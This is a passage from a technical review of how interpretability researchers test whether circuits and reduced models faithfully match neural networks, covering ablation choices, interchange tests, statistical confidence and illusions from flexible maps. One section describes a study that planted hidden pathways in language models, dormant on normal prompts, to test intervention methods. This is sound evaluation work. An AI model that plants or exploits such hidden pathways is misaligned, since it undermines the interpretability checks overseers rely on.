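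The strangest result comes from the July study's "hard pruning" arm, in which Asiaee set the removed units to zero and deleted their outgoing weights. Its IIA was between 0.10 and 0.11 at every size from 32 to 384 units, about what guessing among ten digits would give. With 384 units kept and p = 0.1, random removal scored 0.988 and hard pruning 0.101. The swaps can't have caused the low scores, because the removed units are held at a constant, zero, so the logit error is the same with or without swaps.

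Replacing units with zero instead of their means shifts the logits, but it is hard to see why agreement would be equally bad after removing 128 units or 480. With no units removed, the score is 1.000. A bug that paired the retained units with the wrong outgoing weights would produce this pattern, though that is only a guess. Until someone finds the cause, the hard-pruning scores can't be used as evidence about replacing units with zero.

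## Which interventions to test with, and how many

A swap test on two models produces a single number, but that number is an average over many trials. Asiaee writes such scores as

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input from a chosen population, I is an intervention from a chosen distribution, and Y is the score of one trial, between 0 and 1. For IIA, Y is 1 when the two models give the same answer and 0 when they don't. The experimenter has to choose the intervention distribution because the models don't determine it, and changing it changes what the score measures.

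In the networks that add three numbers, the choice of sources can change IIA greatly. Network B stores x + y in a unit that its output ignores, and its IIA was 6.7% on random pairs of inputs. Its IIA would be 100% if the experimenter drew only sources with the same x + y as the base.

### Mild and severe swaps

In the tests on pruned networks, the intervention distribution depends on p, the probability of swapping each retained unit. At p = 0 no units are swapped, so IIA is ordinary agreement.

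Asiaee tested one pair of models at p = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and scored each trial in three ways: whether the answers were equal, KL divergence, and L2 distance. Asiaee clipped the last two to between 0 and 1 and subtracted them from 1. Up to p = 0.2, all the scores were between 0.94 and 0.99, and their confidence intervals overlapped. At p = 0.5, the score was 0.674 for equal answers and 0.578 for clipped KL, and the intervals no longer overlapped.

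Asiaee correctly concludes that the choice of metric can change the verdict under severe swaps, but the two scores aren't on a common scale, so there was no reason to expect them to be equal. They are similar at small p mainly because both are close to their maximum. The fall in the scores as p increases is more informative, because it means the same reduced model can have a fidelity of 0.95 or 0.67 depending on p.

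The choice of p depends on what the reduced model is for. Someone who wants to predict the effect of editing a few units needs a test with mild swaps. A claim that the two models respond alike to any change in their units should also hold under severe swaps. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small range of distributions, from weak to strong.

### What to put in place of everything outside a circuit

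A circuit becomes a reduced model once someone decides what the components outside it should output. Researchers call this overwriting "ablation", and three kinds are common:

- Zero ablation sets the outside components to zero.
- Mean ablation sets them to their average over a reference set of inputs, so it is mean replacement under another name.
- Resample ablation gives them the values they take on another input, usually a "corrupted" prompt of the same form with its key words changed.

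Mean ablation produces a model that can run alone, because the constants fold into the biases. A circuit under resample ablation needs a second input on every run. Resampling also adds error. If the second input is independent of the first, the expected squared error in a unit's activation is

E[(a′ − a)²] = 2σ²

This is twice the error of mean replacement, so for a single unit in the last hidden layer the logit distortion doubles too.

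Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Their main test case was the GPT-2 circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. They scored it by the share of the logit difference it recovered, which is the circuit's gap between the logits of the right and wrong names divided by the full model's gap.

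The researchers who found the circuit had reported a score of 87%, using mean ablation of whole attention heads. Miller and colleagues kept the same circuit but varied the ablation procedure. Some versions gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Cutting single connections gave higher scores than overwriting a head's output for every later component, and ablating at all positions in the text gave lower scores than sparing the positions named in the circuit.

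Even the order of averaging mattered. Suppose the full model's gap is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the gaps first gives a recovery of 98%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 1,000%) gives 538%. On real prompts, a few percentages reached the tens of thousands. The original 87% came from averaging the gaps first, which hides how badly the circuit fits many individual prompts.

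A second circuit, in the language model Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. It shows how resampling can add false information. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it got about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing. Under resampling, both the ablated model and the circuit got 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. This doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, since they only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

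There is probably no single correct ablation, because the connections a circuit needs can depend on which ablation is used. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program that computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves the information intact because positions are the same in every input. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the correct circuit was defined with the same ablation as the search.

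The choice of ablation therefore helps define the task. In the name example, a circuit tested with zero ablation must work out that a name should come next, as well as which name is right. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one.

### Circuit scores since 2024

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, accept that the second input largely defines the task and therefore fix one for every test prompt. They score a circuit C of a network N by

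f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures the behaviour, for example as a logit difference, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. They compute f for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and summarize the curve in two ways. The area under it rewards performance, so a circuit with f = 1.3 gains from beating the full model. The area between the curve and 1 counts that excess as an error. Only the latter measures faithfulness to the original, and Mueller and colleagues note that earlier studies often mixed the two goals.

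A fixed convention makes scores comparable but doesn't show that the convention is right, and papers still use different ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation with the same formula and adds a reverse test, in which ablating the circuit itself should do as much damage as ablating everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures circuits with zero ablation, then repeats its main experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for a component. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of attention heads under several replacements and does not assume that one circuit is right for every replacement.

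A high score under zero ablation can be misleading. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a Llama model kept much of its accuracy when all heads except those chosen by one method were set to zero. Yet zeroing the chosen heads did much less harm than zeroing a proper circuit. The model could have stayed accurate because the heads were redundant, or because zeroing the others removed interference.

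The choice of ablation method matters little when the effect is very large. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible made the model revert completely to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value from a matched input.

Stricter tests remain hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained to have few connections, which should make their circuits unusually easy to interpret. It reports that the circuits pass a test with mean ablation but are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, and that even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy. Early experiments with activation patching, which copies activations from another run, easily gave good scores but led to unsatisfying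 circuits.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

A score of 87% or 60% doesn't by itself tell us whether a circuit is good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the score with statistical tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half the inputs. With the tolerance they used, the circuit's share had to be between 40% and 60%.
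- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

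| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a date range with a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is an odd measure of faithfulness because it ignores the size of the differences. A circuit fails if it does very slightly worse than the full model on every input, but passes if it does far better on half of them and far worse on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't reveal a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

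Their more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. The circuits for names and years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit could be removed without reducing faithfulness.

Outperforming random circuits of the same size is a much weaker test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits tested outperformed all 100 of the random circuits they were compared with. Very few random sets of connections will contain a complete path for the task, so this result shows little more than that the search method worked at all.

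Shi and colleagues found, surprisingly, that for names and years, knocking out the entire model by resampling did less harm than knocking out the circuit alone. This didn't happen with zero ablation. A possible explanation is that a fully resampled model is running on the corrupted prompt, which is a normal state for it, while resampling only the circuit combines parts of two runs into a state that perhaps no prompt would produce.

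### Activations that no input produces

The most serious objection to interventional tests is that a swap can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and it is unclear why the reduced model should have to match the network there.

Mueller and colleagues repeat a common defence of swaps: they only give each component values that it really takes. This is an advantage over zeros or added noise, but it applies to each component separately. The combination of values can still be new, as in the earlier example of a point outside a disc.

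Grant and colleagues built a small network in which this matters. Four activations feed three ReLU units, and the network answers "A" if their outputs sum to a positive number. Each class has two natural inputs. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to a class B input, which should change the answer to "A". The last row of the table shows an ordinary swap between the network's two class A inputs.

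| State of the four activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
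| First A input with its second activation from the other: (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The intervention succeeds on both B inputs, but on the first it works only through unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. That success is therefore no evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A. Disagreement between the original and a reduced model can be just as uninformative. Any sensible criterion would prune unit 3, and the pruned network matches the original on all four natural inputs. But after the intervention on the first B input, the original outputs "A" and the pruned network doesn't, so the test penalizes the reduced model for omitting a unit that the original never uses on natural inputs.

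One reply is that restricting tests to natural states would defeat much of their purpose. The swap tests revealed affine replacement's unwanted responses only because they broke correlations that hold on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues think the harm depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that some direction in the activations has no effect on later layers, pushing the activations along that direction is the right test, even if the result is unnatural. If the claim is about the mechanism behind ordinary answers, the same push could mislead. They also warn that an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, and nobody can check every context.

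### How often unnatural states mislead

Interventions often produce unnatural states. Grant and colleagues examined three popular ways of intervening on language models, and in each the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from one another. They also found some evidence that this can be harmful, which distance alone doesn't establish. In small networks trained on artificial data, they used interventions to learn which directions stored which variables. The further the altered activations were from natural ones during learning, the lower the IIA on new classes. Penalizing this distance raised IIA on those classes. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a similar penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

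In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen then turned the pathways off to check whether an intervention had succeeded because of them.

Discarding interventions that land far from natural activations was an unreliable safeguard in Liu and Chen's tests, because distance was a poor guide to which successes were genuine. They evaluated distance measures by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen false success (one through a planted pathway) gets a higher score than a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On sentences that call for "he" or "she", two common measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the false successes were usually closer to natural activations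 than the genuine ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, flags activations that are far from natural ones and treats a flagged activation as harmful if its effect on the output is large. Its distance measure had AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks.

Liu and Chen had more success looking at later layers. Their method keeps each later unit within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathway drove single units outside their usual range, the AUROC was 0.82 or higher. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

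In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range units. But checking for such units caught no more than 2.6% of the planted pathways that worked through unusual combinations of ordinary values, so pathways of that kind could be common and go undetected. The rate was also higher when Liu and Chen searched Qwen2.5-7B for interventions outside the directions that normally carry the answer. About 30% of the successes on a grammar task then relied on out-of-range units.

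The objection therefore matters little for Asiaee's pruning experiments, which had no hidden layers after the swapped one. It matters more for circuits that run through many layers. There, a disagreement after a swap may come from a pathway that the model never uses, and no existing method reliably detects when this happens.

### How many interventions are enough

Once someone has chosen the distribution, the remaining question is how precisely a limited number of trials measures the average. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple answer for independent trials with scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n trials is within

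√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true value. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and a margin of ±0.02 takes about 4,600 interventions. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

This guarantee requires choosing n in advance. People often check the score as samples come in and stop when it looks good. Each check gives a lucky run another chance to push the interval above the target. If someone kept sampling and checking forever, a fixed-sample 95% interval would eventually exclude the true value, unless the scores never varied.

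A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ. It therefore stays valid whenever the experimenter decides to stop. Asiaee builds a simple one by dividing the allowed error among all possible sample sizes:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These amounts add up to δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. Using δₙ in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula gives the interval at n trials. After 4,600 trials the margin is ±0.048 instead of ±0.02, and reaching ±0.02 takes about 31,000 trials.

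A betting construction is much cheaper when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it after each trial by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is a bet between −½ and ½, based only on earlier trials. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Any m for which it does reach 20 can be ruled out with 95% confidence.

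If the models agree on every trial and m is 0.9, the largest allowed bet multiplies the money by 1.05 each time, so the money reaches 20 after 62 trials. Asiaee's procedure needs 64 because its first bets are smaller. The table gives the number of trials it took on the digit classifier, at p = 0.1, to establish an IIA of at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Reduced model (units kept of 512) | Estimated IIA | 0.90, betting | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.95, betting | 0.95, Hoeffding |
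|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed (512) | 1.000 | 64 | 889 | 125 | 4,172 |
| Variance (256) | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 | 252 | 6,888 |
| Affine replacement (256) | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 | 342 | 9,849 |
| Random (256) | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 | – | – |
| Variance (128) | 0.917 | 4,725 | over 10,000 | – | – |

The 64 trials for variance pruning are far fewer than 1,141, but 64 is the minimum the method allows, and an unpruned network needs that many too. The trial count therefore can't distinguish a very good reduced model from a perfect one. The number of trials needed rises steeply as the true score approaches the threshold. At p = 0.5, no number of trials could show that any pruned model reaches 0.90, because all the estimates were below 0.70.

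The choice of interval also matters when comparing methods. At p = 0.5 with 256 units kept, affine replacement and random removal differed by an estimated 0.033 on the same trials. Hoeffding's margin of 0.067 left zero as a possible difference, while the betting margin of 0.016 excluded it. Picking the best of many candidates requires a further correction, because the best score is partly due to luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates.

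Asiaee also lets the experimenter concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. To keep the average correct, the experimenter weights each trial by the intervention's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the procedure used, so interventions that come up too often count for less. In the reported comparisons, this rarely reduced the number of trials needed. Showing that one model's IIA was below 0.70 took a median of 88 trials with plain random sampling, 118 with sampling adjusted in response to earlier failures, and 201 with a fixed preference for units with large outgoing weights. Plain sampling was also fastest at establishing high scores.

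### Three heads or thirteen

Asiaee applied the same statistics to GPT-2's name completion. Each trial ran the model on a corrupted prompt but restored some attention heads to the values they have on the clean one. If g is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, the score is

(g(restored) − g(corrupted)) / (g(clean) − g(corrupted))

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. Over 2,000 trials, restoring 3 heads recovered 0.964 of the gap on average, 7 heads recovered 0.959, and 13 heads recovered 0.972. The betting method needed only 110 trials to show that the 3-head circuit recovers at least 0.90, and 102 trials for the 13-head circuit. Showing at least 0.95 took 840 and 357.

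The margins were about ±0.005, so the intervals for 3 and 13 heads overlap slightly. Comparing the two circuits on the same trials might show a difference, but the ten extra heads would still add less than 0.01.

The restored values come from a full run on the clean prompt, so they already contain the results of the earlier layers' computation. The three heads carry the chosen name to the output, and restoring them mostly puts the finished answer back, so it would be wrong to conclude that they do nearly all the computation. As Miller and colleagues point out, restoring clean values in a corrupted run also lets the clean signal travel through connections outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit on a clean prompt is a stricter test of whether the circuit is sufficient.

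The clipping also hides errors. A circuit that recovered 150% of the gap on every prompt would score a perfect 1.0, even though its logits would be far from the original's. Miller and colleagues often found recoveries above 100% for a circuit on this same task, so the unclipped values would be worth knowing.

### Would the search find the same circuit again?

A confidence sequence measures uncertainty about the score of one fixed circuit. It doesn't show whether the search would have produced a different circuit from slightly different data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies this sensitivity to the data in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

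The first measurement was the effect of single connections, which is the change in the output when a connection carries its value from a corrupted prompt. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, so averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean. But computing exact effects takes a lot of compute, so most searches estimate them from gradients, and with those estimates the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search then keeps the connections with the highest averages, so a small change in the averages can move many connections across the cutoff.

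Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 random resamples of each dataset. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the task with later years, two settings for one Llama model produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size limits the overlap to 0.36, which accounts for less than half of the drop from 0.561. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so one could not choose between them by their faithfulness scores.

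Many of the circuits in the study matched the model poorly. On name completion, the Llama circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Searches might be more stable when they find circuits that match the model better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Filtering out components with unstable effects was among the most successful strategies, which suggests that some of the instability is avoidable.

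Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers repeat the search on at least 100 resamples and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. This procedure is a sensible check on a claim that these particular connections matter, but more than one reduced model can be faithful.

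## How freely the two models may be matched up

The same two models can pass an interchange test under one state map and fail it under another. For pruned networks, Asiaee fixes the map in advance by matching each retained unit with itself. Researchers who test a short algorithm usually search for the map that gives the best score, and the more kinds of map they allow, the weaker a high score is as evidence about the network.

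### Directions instead of units

Networks often spread a variable over several units. Suppose two units have activations u + w and u − w, and later layers use u and w separately. On the base input, u is 4 and w is 1, so the activations are 5 and 3. On the source input, u is 10 and w is 3, so they are 13 and 7. Giving the base run the source's u while keeping its own w requires activations of 11 and 9. Copying only the first unit from the source gives 13 and 3, which changes both variables, and copying both units replaces w as well as u.

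Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in the space of activations instead. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, DAS rotates the activations from both runs, copies some of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates back and lets the run continue. For a single direction v of length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. With v = (0.71, 0.71), the formula gives 11 and 9 in the example. DAS learns the rotation by gradient descent. The network and the algorithm stay fixed, and training adjusts only the rotation, so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

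An early test of DAS used a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that researchers could not find groups of units that stored the answer for each pair, but that rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal those answers.

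### A map that does the computation

With a rotation, each swap reads and writes along the same directions. With other invertible linear maps, a swap can read along one direction and write along another, and this extra freedom can make a false claim appear true.

In the earlier adding example, network B has hidden units x + y, x + y + z and z, and the false claim is that it adds z to its stored x + y. The claim failed when the first unit stood for x + y. The map can instead use unit 1, unit 3, and unit 2 minus unit 1 as its coordinates. On the base input (1, 2, 3), all three coordinates are 3. Copying the first from the source input (4, 5, 6) gives 9, 3 and 3, and converting back to hidden units sets unit 2 to 9 + 3 = 12.

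| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Source run | 9 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Base after copying unit 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Base after copying the first new coordinate | 9 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

The claim predicts 12, and under this map its predictions are right for every pair of inputs. But the network still doesn't use unit 1. The map did the addition when it translated the coordinates back into activations. No rotation of the three units can make the predictions right for every pair.

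The options differ in what they let the tester fit:

| Map | What a swap can do | What the tester fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed projection | Copy chosen units | Nothing |
| Rotation (DAS) | Read and write along the same directions | Those directions |
| Any invertible linear map | Read along some directions and write along others | Both sets of directions |
| Any invertible nonlinear map | Send each new combination of values to almost any state of the layer | In practice, a second neural network |

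### Why an unrestricted map proves nothing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof has five premises:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
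- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

By the second premise, a layer's activations identify the input and therefore determine the value of every variable in the algorithm. We can build a map that puts one variable's value in its own coordinate and stores the rest in the spare coordinates. A swap then produces a combination of coordinates that may not correspond to any input. The map has to translate this combination back into activations, but the definition doesn't specify which ones. By the third premise, some activations make the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts, so we choose those. Because the inputs are countable, we can do this for every swap without using the same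 activations twice, which makes IIA 100%.

Such a map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The theorem proves that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. They therefore also ran experiments in which they replaced DAS's rotation with an invertible neural network.

In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, IIA was close to perfect in every layer with the nonlinear map, but it fell substantially in the third layer under rotations. From the rotation result alone, a researcher might conclude that the answers for the separate pairs were no longer available in that layer. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

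The second experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like those about Mary and John. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. The nonlinear map reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size, although only the two largest sizes ever learn the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because untrained models do not satisfy its last premise.

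The search sometimes failed. For an algorithm that simply stores the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% under all the maps, probably because the invertible network was too small.

### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, and the Pythia results give it some support. During training of the 410-million-parameter model, IIA under linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while IIA under an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. The restriction can also hide real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its sequence position in the vector's length, so no fixed direction holds the position.

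Testing the map on new inputs is more informative. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, IIA on the test sentences was low. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names, not how the model represents their order. Testing on held-out sentences with the same names had not revealed this.

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to the theorem by appealing to this kind of generalization. They accept that, under an unrestricted map, a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone could use the map to control the network's outputs in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that a good explanation also has to predict behaviour in new cases. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, the child should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. A map that works only for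 the inputs used to build it doesn't support such predictions.

This reply explains well why the theorem doesn't make all explanations equally good. But the control it concedes is of little use, because building the map requires already knowing the algorithm's answer to every swap. The reply also says that Sutter and colleagues found the maps "strikingly difficult" to identify, which fits the algorithm that stores the first object but not the results on names.

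Another check is to repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high, the map could have produced it even if the network had learned nothing. The eight-layer map fails this check. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the map's score can also depend on structure that training created but the network uses for something else.

### Swaps through a dormant pathway

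Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a single direction found by DAS can mislead in this way. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have activations x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

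With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out the third unit, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction stored x. The swap reads the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and writes it to the dormant one.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2, on the sentences about Mary and John. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to store the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, quote the original figures: swapping along this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, but swapping the layer's entire activations increased it by 8%.

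MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 hidden units feed only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS, however. They found a direction in the residual stream for the same position information and supported it with further tests of how the model uses it.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. Their main point, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Parasite Features*, is that a direction can be faithful even if later layers don't use part of it. Suppose a network writes x equally into two units, but later layers use only the second. The network then stores x along the direction (0.71, 0.71), and swapping along that direction produces exactly the activations that the source would have produced.

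The reply is right that a disconnected part doesn't prove an illusion. The swap in the three-unit example is harder to defend, because it gives the second unit a value of 2 when that unit is zero on every input. Makelov and colleagues mention another interpretation of their results, in which a layer has two genuine pathways that normally cancel each other out and the swap disturbs only one. They think it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such a pair.

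### Joining two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* describes a version of the problem in which neither direction has to be dormant or disconnected. The researchers tested the language model Pythia-1B for an absurd rule that makes the verb singular if the subject of the sentence is a man and plural if it is a woman. The model doesn't follow this rule, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates produced swaps that made the verb's number depend on the subject's gender. As in network B, the map read along one direction (gender) and wrote along another (verb number). Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

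The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output strongly enough, even if the two directions are unrelated. Requiring the map to be linear therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful match. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

The same thing can happen with a more plausible hypothesis than the gender rule. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might store whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from "18 and 11" into "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not find such a variable with rotations, but they did with the slightly freer map. When they removed the two dimensions that this map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12%, with a standard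 deviation of 0.13 points.

The model therefore hardly needs these dimensions for addition, although they are enough to control its answer. This is strong evidence that they don't hold the carry, but not proof, since later layers might compensate for the loss. The drop is also somewhat larger than random removals usually cause. Removing the supposed variable is still an easy and useful check on any learned map.

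### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose copying the network's entire state at the same place as a control, since this involves no fitting, and comparing the effects. Copying only the part along a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts must have the opposite effect on the output. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

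In six language models, DAS found a direction with a significant effect at 4,300 of 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region. The change of input reached all 4,630, but copying the whole state there had no clear effect on the answer. Most of the effects DAS found were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

Much of the excess arises because the usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer, even after the effect exceeds what the network itself produces. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the whole-state effect instead, the results stayed close to it. IIA can also be inflated. At 8,800 of 16,489 places where the DAS effect was significantly larger than the whole-state effect, DAS accuracy was also significantly higher.

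This control can fail to detect an illusion, because in the three-unit example the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. An effect larger than the whole state's doesn't prove an illusion either, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream had one (140.7% against 123.6%). The comparison also makes sense only if the swap should produce the source's own answer. In the adding example, the right result is a mixture, 12, but copying the whole state gives 15.

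### Several faithful models of one network

Different reduced models can pass the same test even without a flexible map. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, find that different circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. They also find that different algorithms can all reach an IIA of 100% on one network, and that one algorithm can match several of the network's subspaces equally well.

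Different algorithms can each have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on the same network. For example, a network with hidden units x, y and z might output their sum. One algorithm adds x and y first, another y and z, and a third x and z. We match each algorithm's intermediate sum with the two units that hold its parts. If we copy x and y from a run where (x, y, z) is (4, 5, 6) into a run where it is (1, 2, 3), the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the first algorithm predicts. The other two algorithms also pass their own tests, so all three have an IIA of 100%.

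These results don't conflict. All three algorithms are faithful in the sense that each correctly predicts how the network responds when someone changes a particular pair of units together. But it would be false to say that the network adds x and y first, because it adds all three numbers in one step. Since more than one algorithm fits, a researcher can't claim to have found the one true algorithm, though they can still make the narrower claim that a reduced model matches the network under a stated map and a stated set of interventions.

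When the rival accounts do conflict, more swaps of the same kind may not show which is right, because IIA compares only final outputs. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. Telling such accounts apart requires testing the intermediate steps or intervening on variables that the first test left alone.

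Non-uniqueness becomes a serious problem for faithfulness when the map is so flexible that false algorithms also pass. One test is to run the same search on a rule that the network certainly doesn't follow, such as the one about gender and verbs. If that rule scores as well as the serious hypothesis, the score is no evidence for either. But uniqueness would not establish faithfulness. *Parasite Features* notes that the only possible match between an algorithm and a network could still depend on two unrelated directions.

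### What a fixed projection gains and loses

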